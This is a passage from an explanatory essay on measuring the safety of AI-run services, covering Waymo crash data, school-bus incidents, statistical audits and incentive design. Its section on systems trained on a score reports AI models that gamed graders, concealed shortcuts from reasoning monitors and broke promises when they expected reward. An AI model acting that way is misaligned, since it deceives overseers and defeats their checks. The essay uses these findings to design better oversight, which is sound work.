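Finally, people don't report every crash to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the researchers divided the human injury rate by 0.68. This correction favours Waymo, but without it Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. The researchers made no such correction for crashes that caused serious injuries or set off airbags.

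### Objections to the comparison

The most obvious objection is that Waymo is assessing its own safety. Waymo answers that the law requires it to report crashes, that journals have reviewed its methods and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. These are good answers as long as the reports are honest. In 2023, California revoked the driverless permit of Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, after claims that Cruise had shown officials a video of a crash but stopped it before the part where its car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet.

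The serious-injury figure is based on only three crashes, and Waymo leaves out cases where it hasn't obtained a police report, so a few missing reports could double the count. By June 2026, all driverless-car companies had reported a total of seven crashes with serious injuries and two deaths since 2021. Even if Waymo had been involved in all nine, its rate would be about 84% below the benchmark.

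The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo says it wants to know how its cars change the current level of safety, which includes those drivers. That comparison is reasonable for a city, but a passenger may be choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver in a new car. The closest evidence for that choice comes from a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general, and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars. Claims also reflect who was responsible for a crash better than crash counts do.

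Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, so fewer people are inside to get hurt. This probably explains little of the difference, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. It also varies widely between cities. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's San Francisco area and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates in the same areas are 0.67 and 0.56. More than half of the 1,024 expected crashes come from San Francisco, so an error in that city's benchmark would noticeably change the headline figure, but it wouldn't reverse the result. If human drivers everywhere crashed as rarely as they do in Phoenix, Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 would still be about two thirds lower.

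In June 2025 Waymo (2025) refocused its public page on the most severe outcomes. The Social Security Administration also changed which figures it displayed, but Waymo kept the rates for minor collisions in its downloads. It has a good reason for giving them less prominence, since human drivers don't report about 60% of crashes that damage only property.

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes (88 of 183) were front-to-rear collisions, and it had only 48% fewer of these than human drivers. The data don't show how many happened because a Waymo car braked suddenly and the driver behind couldn't stop. California's new braking reports could help show this, but the state requires them only for test cars.

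The last weakness is harder to address. Waymo pools all its miles, including those driven with older software. That makes the estimates more precise, but an average over several years is weak evidence of how last month's software release performs.

### Deaths and the rule of three

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison of deaths because its cars haven't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The United States as a whole has had about 1.1 to 1.4 road deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

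A simple rule shows how far a fleet would have to drive. If deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in M miles is e^(−rM). That chance falls to 5% when r × M is about 3. So after M miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ M

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a fleet's rate is below 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, a typical recent figure, it would have to drive:

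3 ÷ (1.26 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 240 million miles

That assumes nobody dies. Each death raises the distance:

| Deaths observed | Upper limit on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.26 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ M | 240 million |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ M | 380 million |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ M | 500 million |

(The sums are simpler than for the Kenyan trial, which compared two groups of patients, because the human death rate comes from trillions of miles and has hardly any random error.)

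A fleet much safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. If its true death rate were half the human rate, it would have a 22% chance of driving 240 million miles without a death. If its rate were 80% below the human rate, the chance would be 55%.

Waymo passed 240 million miles in the first half of 2026. The two deaths reported to NHTSA since 2021 could have involved any company's cars. If Waymo's cars were involved in both, its observed rate would be 0.7 deaths per 100 million miles, but the upper limit on its rate would be 2.3, which is above the national average. The data therefore wouldn't show whether Waymo was more dangerous than human drivers.

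The national average isn't quite the right comparison either. It includes freeways and country roads, and it counts deaths per mile driven by all vehicles. That makes it a harsh standard for a single fleet because, as in the example of the two colliding drivers, a death in a crash between two cars counts once nationally but would count against both fleets.

By the same rule, a regulator can learn little from crashes before a service begins. California now requires 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before a company can deploy driverless cars. A company that drove those miles without injuring anybody would have shown only that its injury crash rate was below 60 per million miles, which is 16 times the human benchmark. The state therefore has to rely on the other evidence it requests, which includes a "safety case" (a structured argument for why the cars are safe) and the data on braking,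 failures and immobilisations.

### Cars that passed stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo described the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software was designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a stopped bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way.

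On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case of one of its cars illegally passing a school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a bus. Because the cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency concluded that there had probably been other incidents. Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December it recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. By then Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). None of the incidents led to a collision.

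Waymo's crash averages did not show the problem. At two million miles a week, its cars drove about 18 million miles between the wide release of the faulty software in mid-September and the end of the update. Human drivers would have injured about six pedestrians over that distance, and Waymo's cars, at their usual rate, would have injured none or one. If a car had hit a child beside a bus, Waymo's total of injured pedestrians would have risen from 7 to 8, and its reduction in pedestrian injuries compared with human drivers would have fallen from 93% to 91%. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported that Waymo still cited its low rate of pedestrian injuries when it announced the recall.

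Stopping for a school bus is a process measure, and here it was better than the outcome measure at revealing the fault. Breaches were common enough to notice within weeks, and the reason for the rule is clear without a controlled trial. The school district also didn't have to rely on Waymo's logs, because school buses in Austin carry cameras that film any vehicle passing the stop arm.

The breaches don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous around school buses than human drivers are. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 in which six vehicles passed the same stopped bus. Five had human drivers, and the other was a Waymo car, which was the first to stop. But a faulty software release, unlike a careless driver, can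 make thousands of cars repeat the same mistake until the company replaces it.

That incident happened two months after the update, and the immediate cause was different. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. The human assistant was supposed to be a safeguard but had overruled a car that was behaving correctly. A takeover count would have missed this too, since nobody took control of the car.

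In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The passings therefore continued, but the update may still have reduced them. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, so even a much lower rate afterwards could produce most of the incidents if the agency counted them over a long enough period.

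Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the agency has not made the total public, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Citations depend on somebody seeing the car and reporting it, so their absence is weak evidence. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which Waymo's cars passed illegally, before and after the update. Waymo's sensors should have recorded most of those encounters, and the bus cameras could provide a check on a sample.

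## Choosing a mix of measures for an AI-run service

Crash counts suggest that Waymo's cars are much safer overall than human drivers, but they didn't show that the cars were passing stopped school buses. Health researchers have argued for half a century about whether overseers should put outcome or process measures first.

### Results first or process first

In 1974 the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academy of Sciences, concluded that "Quality should be measured by results." Mildred Morehead, a member of the committee that wrote the statement, dissented because she thought too much emphasis on outcomes would damage efforts to improve medical practice.

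McAuliffe (1979), in *Measuring the Quality of Medical Care*, found the case for outcome measures weak. A patient can die after excellent care or recover after poor care. One reviewer objected that doctors often don't know which procedures work, so inspectors have to go by results. McAuliffe replied that researchers run randomised trials because so many things besides care affect results. Those things also affect hospitals' death rates, and an inspector comparing the rates has no trial to separate their effects from the effect of care.

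McAuliffe noted that crude death rates were higher in teaching hospitals than in others, and higher in accredited hospitals than in unaccredited ones, presumably because they treated sicker patients. In a study of surgery at 34 hospitals, the type of operation and the patients' physical condition accounted for 74% of the variation in death rates. Another study adjusted for differences between patients and found that the characteristics of hospitals and surgeons explained at most 1% of the variation in outcomes. Those characteristics included size, spending and qualifications, which are poor stand-ins for quality, so the 1% is a poor guide to how much good care matters. But McAuliffe thought that researchers had not tested process measures properly, so he didn't claim that they were known to be better than outcome measures.

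Lilford, Brown and Nicholl were firmer in *Use of process measures to monitor the quality of clinical practice* (2007). They accepted outcomes as a reason to investigate a hospital but not as a basis for rewards or penalties. They cited modelling in which more than half of the hospitals with the worst care had death rates in the normal range. They also objected that a hospital with a high death rate is branded as bad, yet its staff can't tell from that rate what to fix.

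The argument for process measures is weaker for AI-run services than for hospitals. It depends on knowing which steps lead to good outcomes, and there is little trial evidence on which steps in an automated phone call lead to a correct benefit payment. It also depends on trustworthy records, and an AI system often writes the records of its own work.

Some of the objections to outcome measures are also weaker for AI-run services. A hospital may have only a few dozen deaths a year from a given condition, but a national phone line could have thousands of unresolved calls a week, so chance matters much less. Software can also easily assign callers at random to the AI or to staff, which removes the differences between patients that worried McAuliffe. Where outcomes are common and appear quickly, the overseer of an AI-run service should give them more weight than Lilford and his co-authors gave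 them in hospitals.

### What a reward does to unrewarded work

Every measure of process or outcome leaves something out. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens to the unmeasured part of a job when an employer pays for the measured part. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but they might also neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to concentrate on what the test covers.

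In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between tasks and receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. The worker will do a certain amount for the wage alone. When two tasks are equally tiring per hour, the worker will do both only if an extra hour earns the same bonus on each. If nobody can measure the second task, it earns no bonus, so even a small bonus for the first draws all the effort there. They prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus.

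Here is an invented example. A team runs a benefits phone line and works 40 hours a week. Each hour it spends on speed lets the line answer 10 calls. With no checking, 20% of the answers are correct, and each hour of checking adds 2.5 percentage points:

callers helped = 10 × hours on speed × (0.20 + 0.025 × hours on checking)

Suppose any bonus persuades the team to work 10 extra hours.

| How the office pays | Hours on speed | Hours on checking | Calls answered | Answers correct | Callers helped |
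|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage, and the office sets the split | 24 | 16 | 240 | 60% | 144 |
| Bonus for each call answered | 50 | 0 | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| Bonus for each correct answer | 29 | 21 | 290 | 72.5% | 210 |

With a bonus for each call, the team works longer and answers twice as many calls, but it helps 31% fewer people. The number of people who get a wrong answer rises from 96 to 400. The last row shows what the office could gain by measuring correct answers, if it could measure them reliably.

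Real workers don't usually abandon a task as soon as they stop being paid for it, because most of them care about doing the job properly. In a more general version of the model, the best bonus for one task shrinks as the other becomes harder to measure, but grows if doing one task makes the other easier. For that reason, rewarding doctors for their adenoma detection rates was fairly safe until software could raise those rates mainly by finding tiny growths.

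Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other remedies that suit AI-run services. An employer can restrict what workers do when it can't measure how well they do it. A benefits office could forbid its AI system from ending a call until the caller confirms that the question has been answered. An employer can also give tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are hard to measure to different workers. The AI could handle address changes, which the office can check in its own records, while salaried staff handle disputes and bereavements.

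### Systems trained on a score

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. A grader, often another program, scores the system's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A nurse who earns a bonus for paperwork may still wash her hands out of habit or conscience, but reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the score over a very large number of attempts, including tricks the developers never intended to reward. Other parts of a system's training may discourage such tricks, but an overseer can't assume they will.

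Penalties can go wrong in the same way. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any model Google released.

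During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less.

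Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. An overseer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that most of the problem had gone away.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training. A version from late in training broke an explicit promise 87% of the time after being taught that its grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after being taught that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

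If a system behaves well because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour, its test results are a poor guide to what it will do when it thinks nobody is checking. An overseer should therefore judge a service partly by measures that the developer doesn't use in training, and apply them to cases that neither the operator nor the system can identify beforehand.

This conflicts with the need to tell the operator what went wrong. One compromise is to split the audit. If auditors check 400 cases a month, they could give the operator full details of 100 to learn from, keep the other 300 secret and use those to calculate the official score. For a service that resolves about 70% of cases, this would increase the score's margin of error only from 4.5 to 5.2 percentage points.

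### A mix of five measures

No single measure can detect every important failure, but one measure can detect failures that another misses. The table sets out a mix of measures for an AI-run service.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | Who should hold the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of everyone in need | People who never got through or never applied | Whether the service helped the people it reached | A public agency with its own list of people in need |
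| Process steps with causal evidence | Known faults, often within weeks | Mistakes that don't correspond to a listed step | Someone other than the operator, where possible |
| Outcomes against a comparison group | Whether the service made people better off | Harms too rare or too slow to show up, and the reason for a bad result | The agency that keeps the benefit, health or accident records |
| Random independent audits | Common failures and false entries in the operator's records | Rare harms, and people who never contacted the service | An auditor that the operator doesn't choose |
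| Balancing measures | Foreseeable ways to raise the score at users' expense | Ways that nobody foresaw | The regulator, with its own complaints line |

Coverage measures should count people rather than calls, which are what the Social Security Administration counts. The operator can't supply the number of people in need because it knows only about those who contact it. A ministry should also count the staff who can take over when the AI fails, since similar staff counts in India predicted where higher coverage would do harm.

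The list of process steps to monitor should be short. A step belongs on it if trials have shown that it improves outcomes, or if its purpose is obvious, as with stopping for a school bus. Lilford and colleagues add that the step must matter enough to justify the effort, because staff may neglect care that nobody monitors. They find process measures particularly useful when harm takes years to appear, as when a clinic fails to check a diabetic patient's urine for protein. The overseer should score each step separately, because an all-or-nothing score like Medicare's sepsis measure doesn't show which step failed.

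To measure outcomes, the overseer could randomly assign a tenth of users to staff instead of the AI, as a control group much like the one in Medicare's ACCESS scheme. Unlike a one-off trial, this comparison can continue as the software changes. If denying anyone the AI would be wrong, the overseer can introduce it district by district in a random order.

Outcomes can also serve as an alarm. Lilford and colleagues suggest investigating when a result is at least three standard deviations from normal. This works well for common harms but badly for rare ones, which must rise by a larger percentage to trigger an investigation. For independent events, the standard deviation of a count is roughly the square root of the normal count. If a service normally causes 100 wrongly stopped payments a month, the standard deviation is 10 and the alarm goes off at 130, a rise of 30%. If it normally causes 4,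 the standard deviation is 2 and the alarm goes off at 10, a rise of 150%.

Auditors should draw their cases from a complete list that includes abandoned calls and cases the AI closed by itself. They should also look beyond the transcript by asking the user or checking an independent record, because people who judge from records alone can reach different conclusions from those who met the patient, as in the Nigerian study. A fixed list of questions makes auditors agree more often, but an open-ended review can catch errors that the list leaves out, so an audit should include both. Two people should judge some of the cases, because reviewers can disagree. McAuliffe cites a study in which doctors' judgments of patients' outcomes had an average correlation of only 0.61.

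To choose a balancing measure, the overseer can look for the easiest way to improve the main score. On a phone line, that might be to hang up on callers, so the overseer should count repeat calls and calls that the system ends. California's count of stranded driverless cars serves as a balancing measure for crash rates.

A poor result on any of the five measures should be enough to start an investigation. Payments and penalties need stronger evidence, such as a random audit or a randomised comparison. Even then the payments should be modest, because any mix of measures will leave out something that matters.

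### Proposals for monitoring clinical AI

Two recent American proposals cover AI tools used in hospitals and clinics. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from Duke University's health policy institute, concentrates on incidents. It proposes that each health system keep a searchable list of its AI tools, name a person responsible for each one and set safety thresholds before launch. If a tool crossed a threshold, staff would follow an agreed plan, which might include switching the tool off. The team overseeing a tool would be separate from the team running it.

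*AI Monitoring*, a blog post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American non-profit, concentrates on performance. It recommends tracking a tool's accuracy, patient outcomes and whether clinicians use the tool as intended.

| Part of the mix | Joyce and colleagues | IHI |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Lists the tools in use, not the patients who need them | Tracks use by clinicians, not reach among patients |
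| Process | Errors and loss of accuracy over time | Accuracy, including how often an alert is right |
| Outcomes | Incidents and near misses, with pooled data from many hospitals as an option | Deaths, readmissions and gaps between groups, without a comparison group |
| Random independent audits | Not required | Not required |
| Balancing measures | Whether safeguards disrupt care | Ignored alerts and disrupted work |

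IHI gives an example of a misleading accuracy score. A model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital passed the usual statistical test of how well a model ranks patients by risk. But most of the patients it flagged as high-risk did not return.

Both can be true. Suppose, for example, that 80 of 1,000 patients will return. The model flags 60 of them (75%) and also flags 240 of the 920 who won't (26%). It clearly distinguishes between the two groups, but only 60 of its 300 alerts (one in five) are right. Nurses who get mostly false alarms may start to ignore every alert.

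Duke's health system has added an AI flag to its ordinary incident reports, so that a reviewer who knows about AI can help investigate. The flag costs little and can reveal rare harms that a random audit would miss. But Joyce and colleagues acknowledge that patients often don't know a tool was involved in their care, and staff may not know either. Incident reports therefore can't show how common errors are. For example, if staff report 5% of AI errors, 10 reports would mean 200 errors. If training then raises that share to 10%, the number of reports will double even though the tool is no worse.

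Both proposals leave monitoring mainly to the organisation that chose the tool. Separate teams help, but they still answer to the same managers. Joyce and colleagues also suggest that Medicare could use its quality measures to encourage hospitals to adopt these arrangements. These would be structure measures, rewarding hospitals for having committees and inventories, which have no established link to patients' safety.

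The most promising idea in the white paper is pooling data between hospitals. Joyce and colleagues point to a registry run by the American College of Radiology, which automatically collects results from certain AI tools and reports back to each hospital. A fault that affects one patient in 2,000 could go unnoticed for a long time in a small hospital but show up quickly in data from a hundred hospitals.

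### A service that reports 90% of cases resolved

Suppose a benefits office hires a company to run an AI phone line. Each month 20,000 people need help and 10,000 of them call, once each. The company reports that it resolves 90% of cases, and the office pays it $10 for each one. An independent auditor then picks 400 cases at random, contacts the callers, checks the office's records and finds that 280 cases (70%) were resolved. The margin of error is:

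1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.045

The true share is therefore probably between 65.5% and 74.5%. Chance can't explain the gap, because if the company's figure were right, the auditor would expect about 360 resolved cases, give or take 12.

The auditor can also compare each result with the company's own label.

| | Auditor: resolved | Auditor: not resolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company: resolved | 276 | 84 | 360 |
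| Company: not resolved | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 280 | 120 | 400 |

Almost a quarter of the cases that the company marked as resolved were not. The company marked only 36 of the 120 failures as unresolved, so an inspector who reviewed only those cases would have missed the other 84, or 70% of the failures. Those 84 cases are the place to start, because if most of them were calls that the system ended after one answer, the company would know what to change.

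This result isn't a reason to switch the AI off, since staff might do no better. Suppose the office had sent some callers to staff at random, and the auditor checked 400 of those cases and found 74% resolved. The 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Staff might also have time for only 5,000 calls a month. At 74%, they would resolve 3,700 cases, compared with the AI's 7,000.

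The bigger problem is the 10,000 people who never call. Effective coverage is 50% × 70%, or 35%, whereas the company's figure would imply 45%. If the company raised its resolution rate by 10 percentage points, 1,000 more people would get help. If the office persuaded another 10% of the people in need to call, and the quality of service didn't fall, 1,400 more would get help.

Suppose also that none of the 400 audited cases involved serious harm, such as the AI wrongly stopping someone's payments. By the rule of three, serious harm could still occur in up to 3 ÷ 400, or 0.75%, of cases, which would be up to 75 people a month. To find them, the office should search all its records for payments that stopped soon after a call.

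Finally, the office should base payment on the share of all cases that audits find resolved. It now pays $90,000 a month for 9,000 reported resolutions. Under the new arrangement it would pay about $70,000, and the company would earn nothing extra by marking a case as resolved. In any one month, sampling error could move the payment up or down by about $4,500. Over a year of monthly audits, the margin of error on the audited share would shrink to about 1.3 percentage points.

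### Cost, delay and privacy

IHI says that tracking patients' outcomes takes a lot of time and expertise, and that most health systems don't yet have the staff or money to do it thoroughly. Randomly auditing a large service need cost little more than auditing a small one, because the precision of the audit depends on the number of cases checked and hardly at all on the size of the service. Auditing 400 cases gives a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points whether the phone line takes 10,000 calls a month or 10 million. If each case cost $30 to audit, the benefits office would spend $12,000 a month and save $20,000 in payments for cases that the company hadn't resolved.

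Small services would find this harder. If 20 clinics shared 400 audits a month, each would get 20, with a margin of about 20 points. After a year, each clinic's margin would be about 6 points, which is small enough to spot serious problems. The same applies to small groups of users. If only 40 of the audited callers had a disability, the margin for them would be about 15 points, so the auditor should sample more of them and reduce their weight in the overall figure.

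AI could reduce the cost by reading every case and passing the doubtful ones to people. But a model may rate a similar model's work too highly, as seems to have happened in the first Kenyan study. The auditor should use a model from a different developer, and have people check a random sample of the cases it approves as well as those it rejects.

Some outcomes, such as strokes and cancers, take so long to appear that the operator will have replaced the software by then. An audit can't remove that delay, so the overseer has to rely on process steps backed by good evidence. Other outcomes, such as whether a caller got the right form, are usually clear within weeks, so an audit can compare one release with the next. If a new release cut the true resolution rate from 70% to 60%, auditing about 350 cases from each release would give an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Detecting a fall to 67%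 with the same probability would take about 3,800 cases from each.

It helps if the operator gives a new release to a random half of users first. The auditor can then compare two groups from the same weeks, and a seasonal change in the kinds of calls won't look like a fault in the software. If the release is worse, half the users will have avoided it.

The privacy objection is more serious. An auditor who checks what happened to a caller has to see personal records, and some callers will not want a stranger asking about their disability claim. Random sampling limits the intrusion, since 400 cases are 4% of the calls in the example. For simple requests, the office can check its own records without contacting anyone and give the auditor only the result. The operator needs only totals and anonymised examples. The office should announce the audit publicly and give people a way to check that a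 call is genuine, because an unexpected call about benefits looks a lot like fraud.

Callers must be free to refuse, and those who refuse may differ from those who agree. Suppose only 300 of the 400 callers take part, and the service had resolved the cases of 210 of them, which is still 70%. The true figure for the sample would be 52.5% if the service had failed all the missing callers, and 77.5% if it had helped them all. Even the higher figure, with sampling error added, is less than 82%. The auditor could therefore still reject the company's 90% figure, but could no longer say precisely how many people the service had helped.
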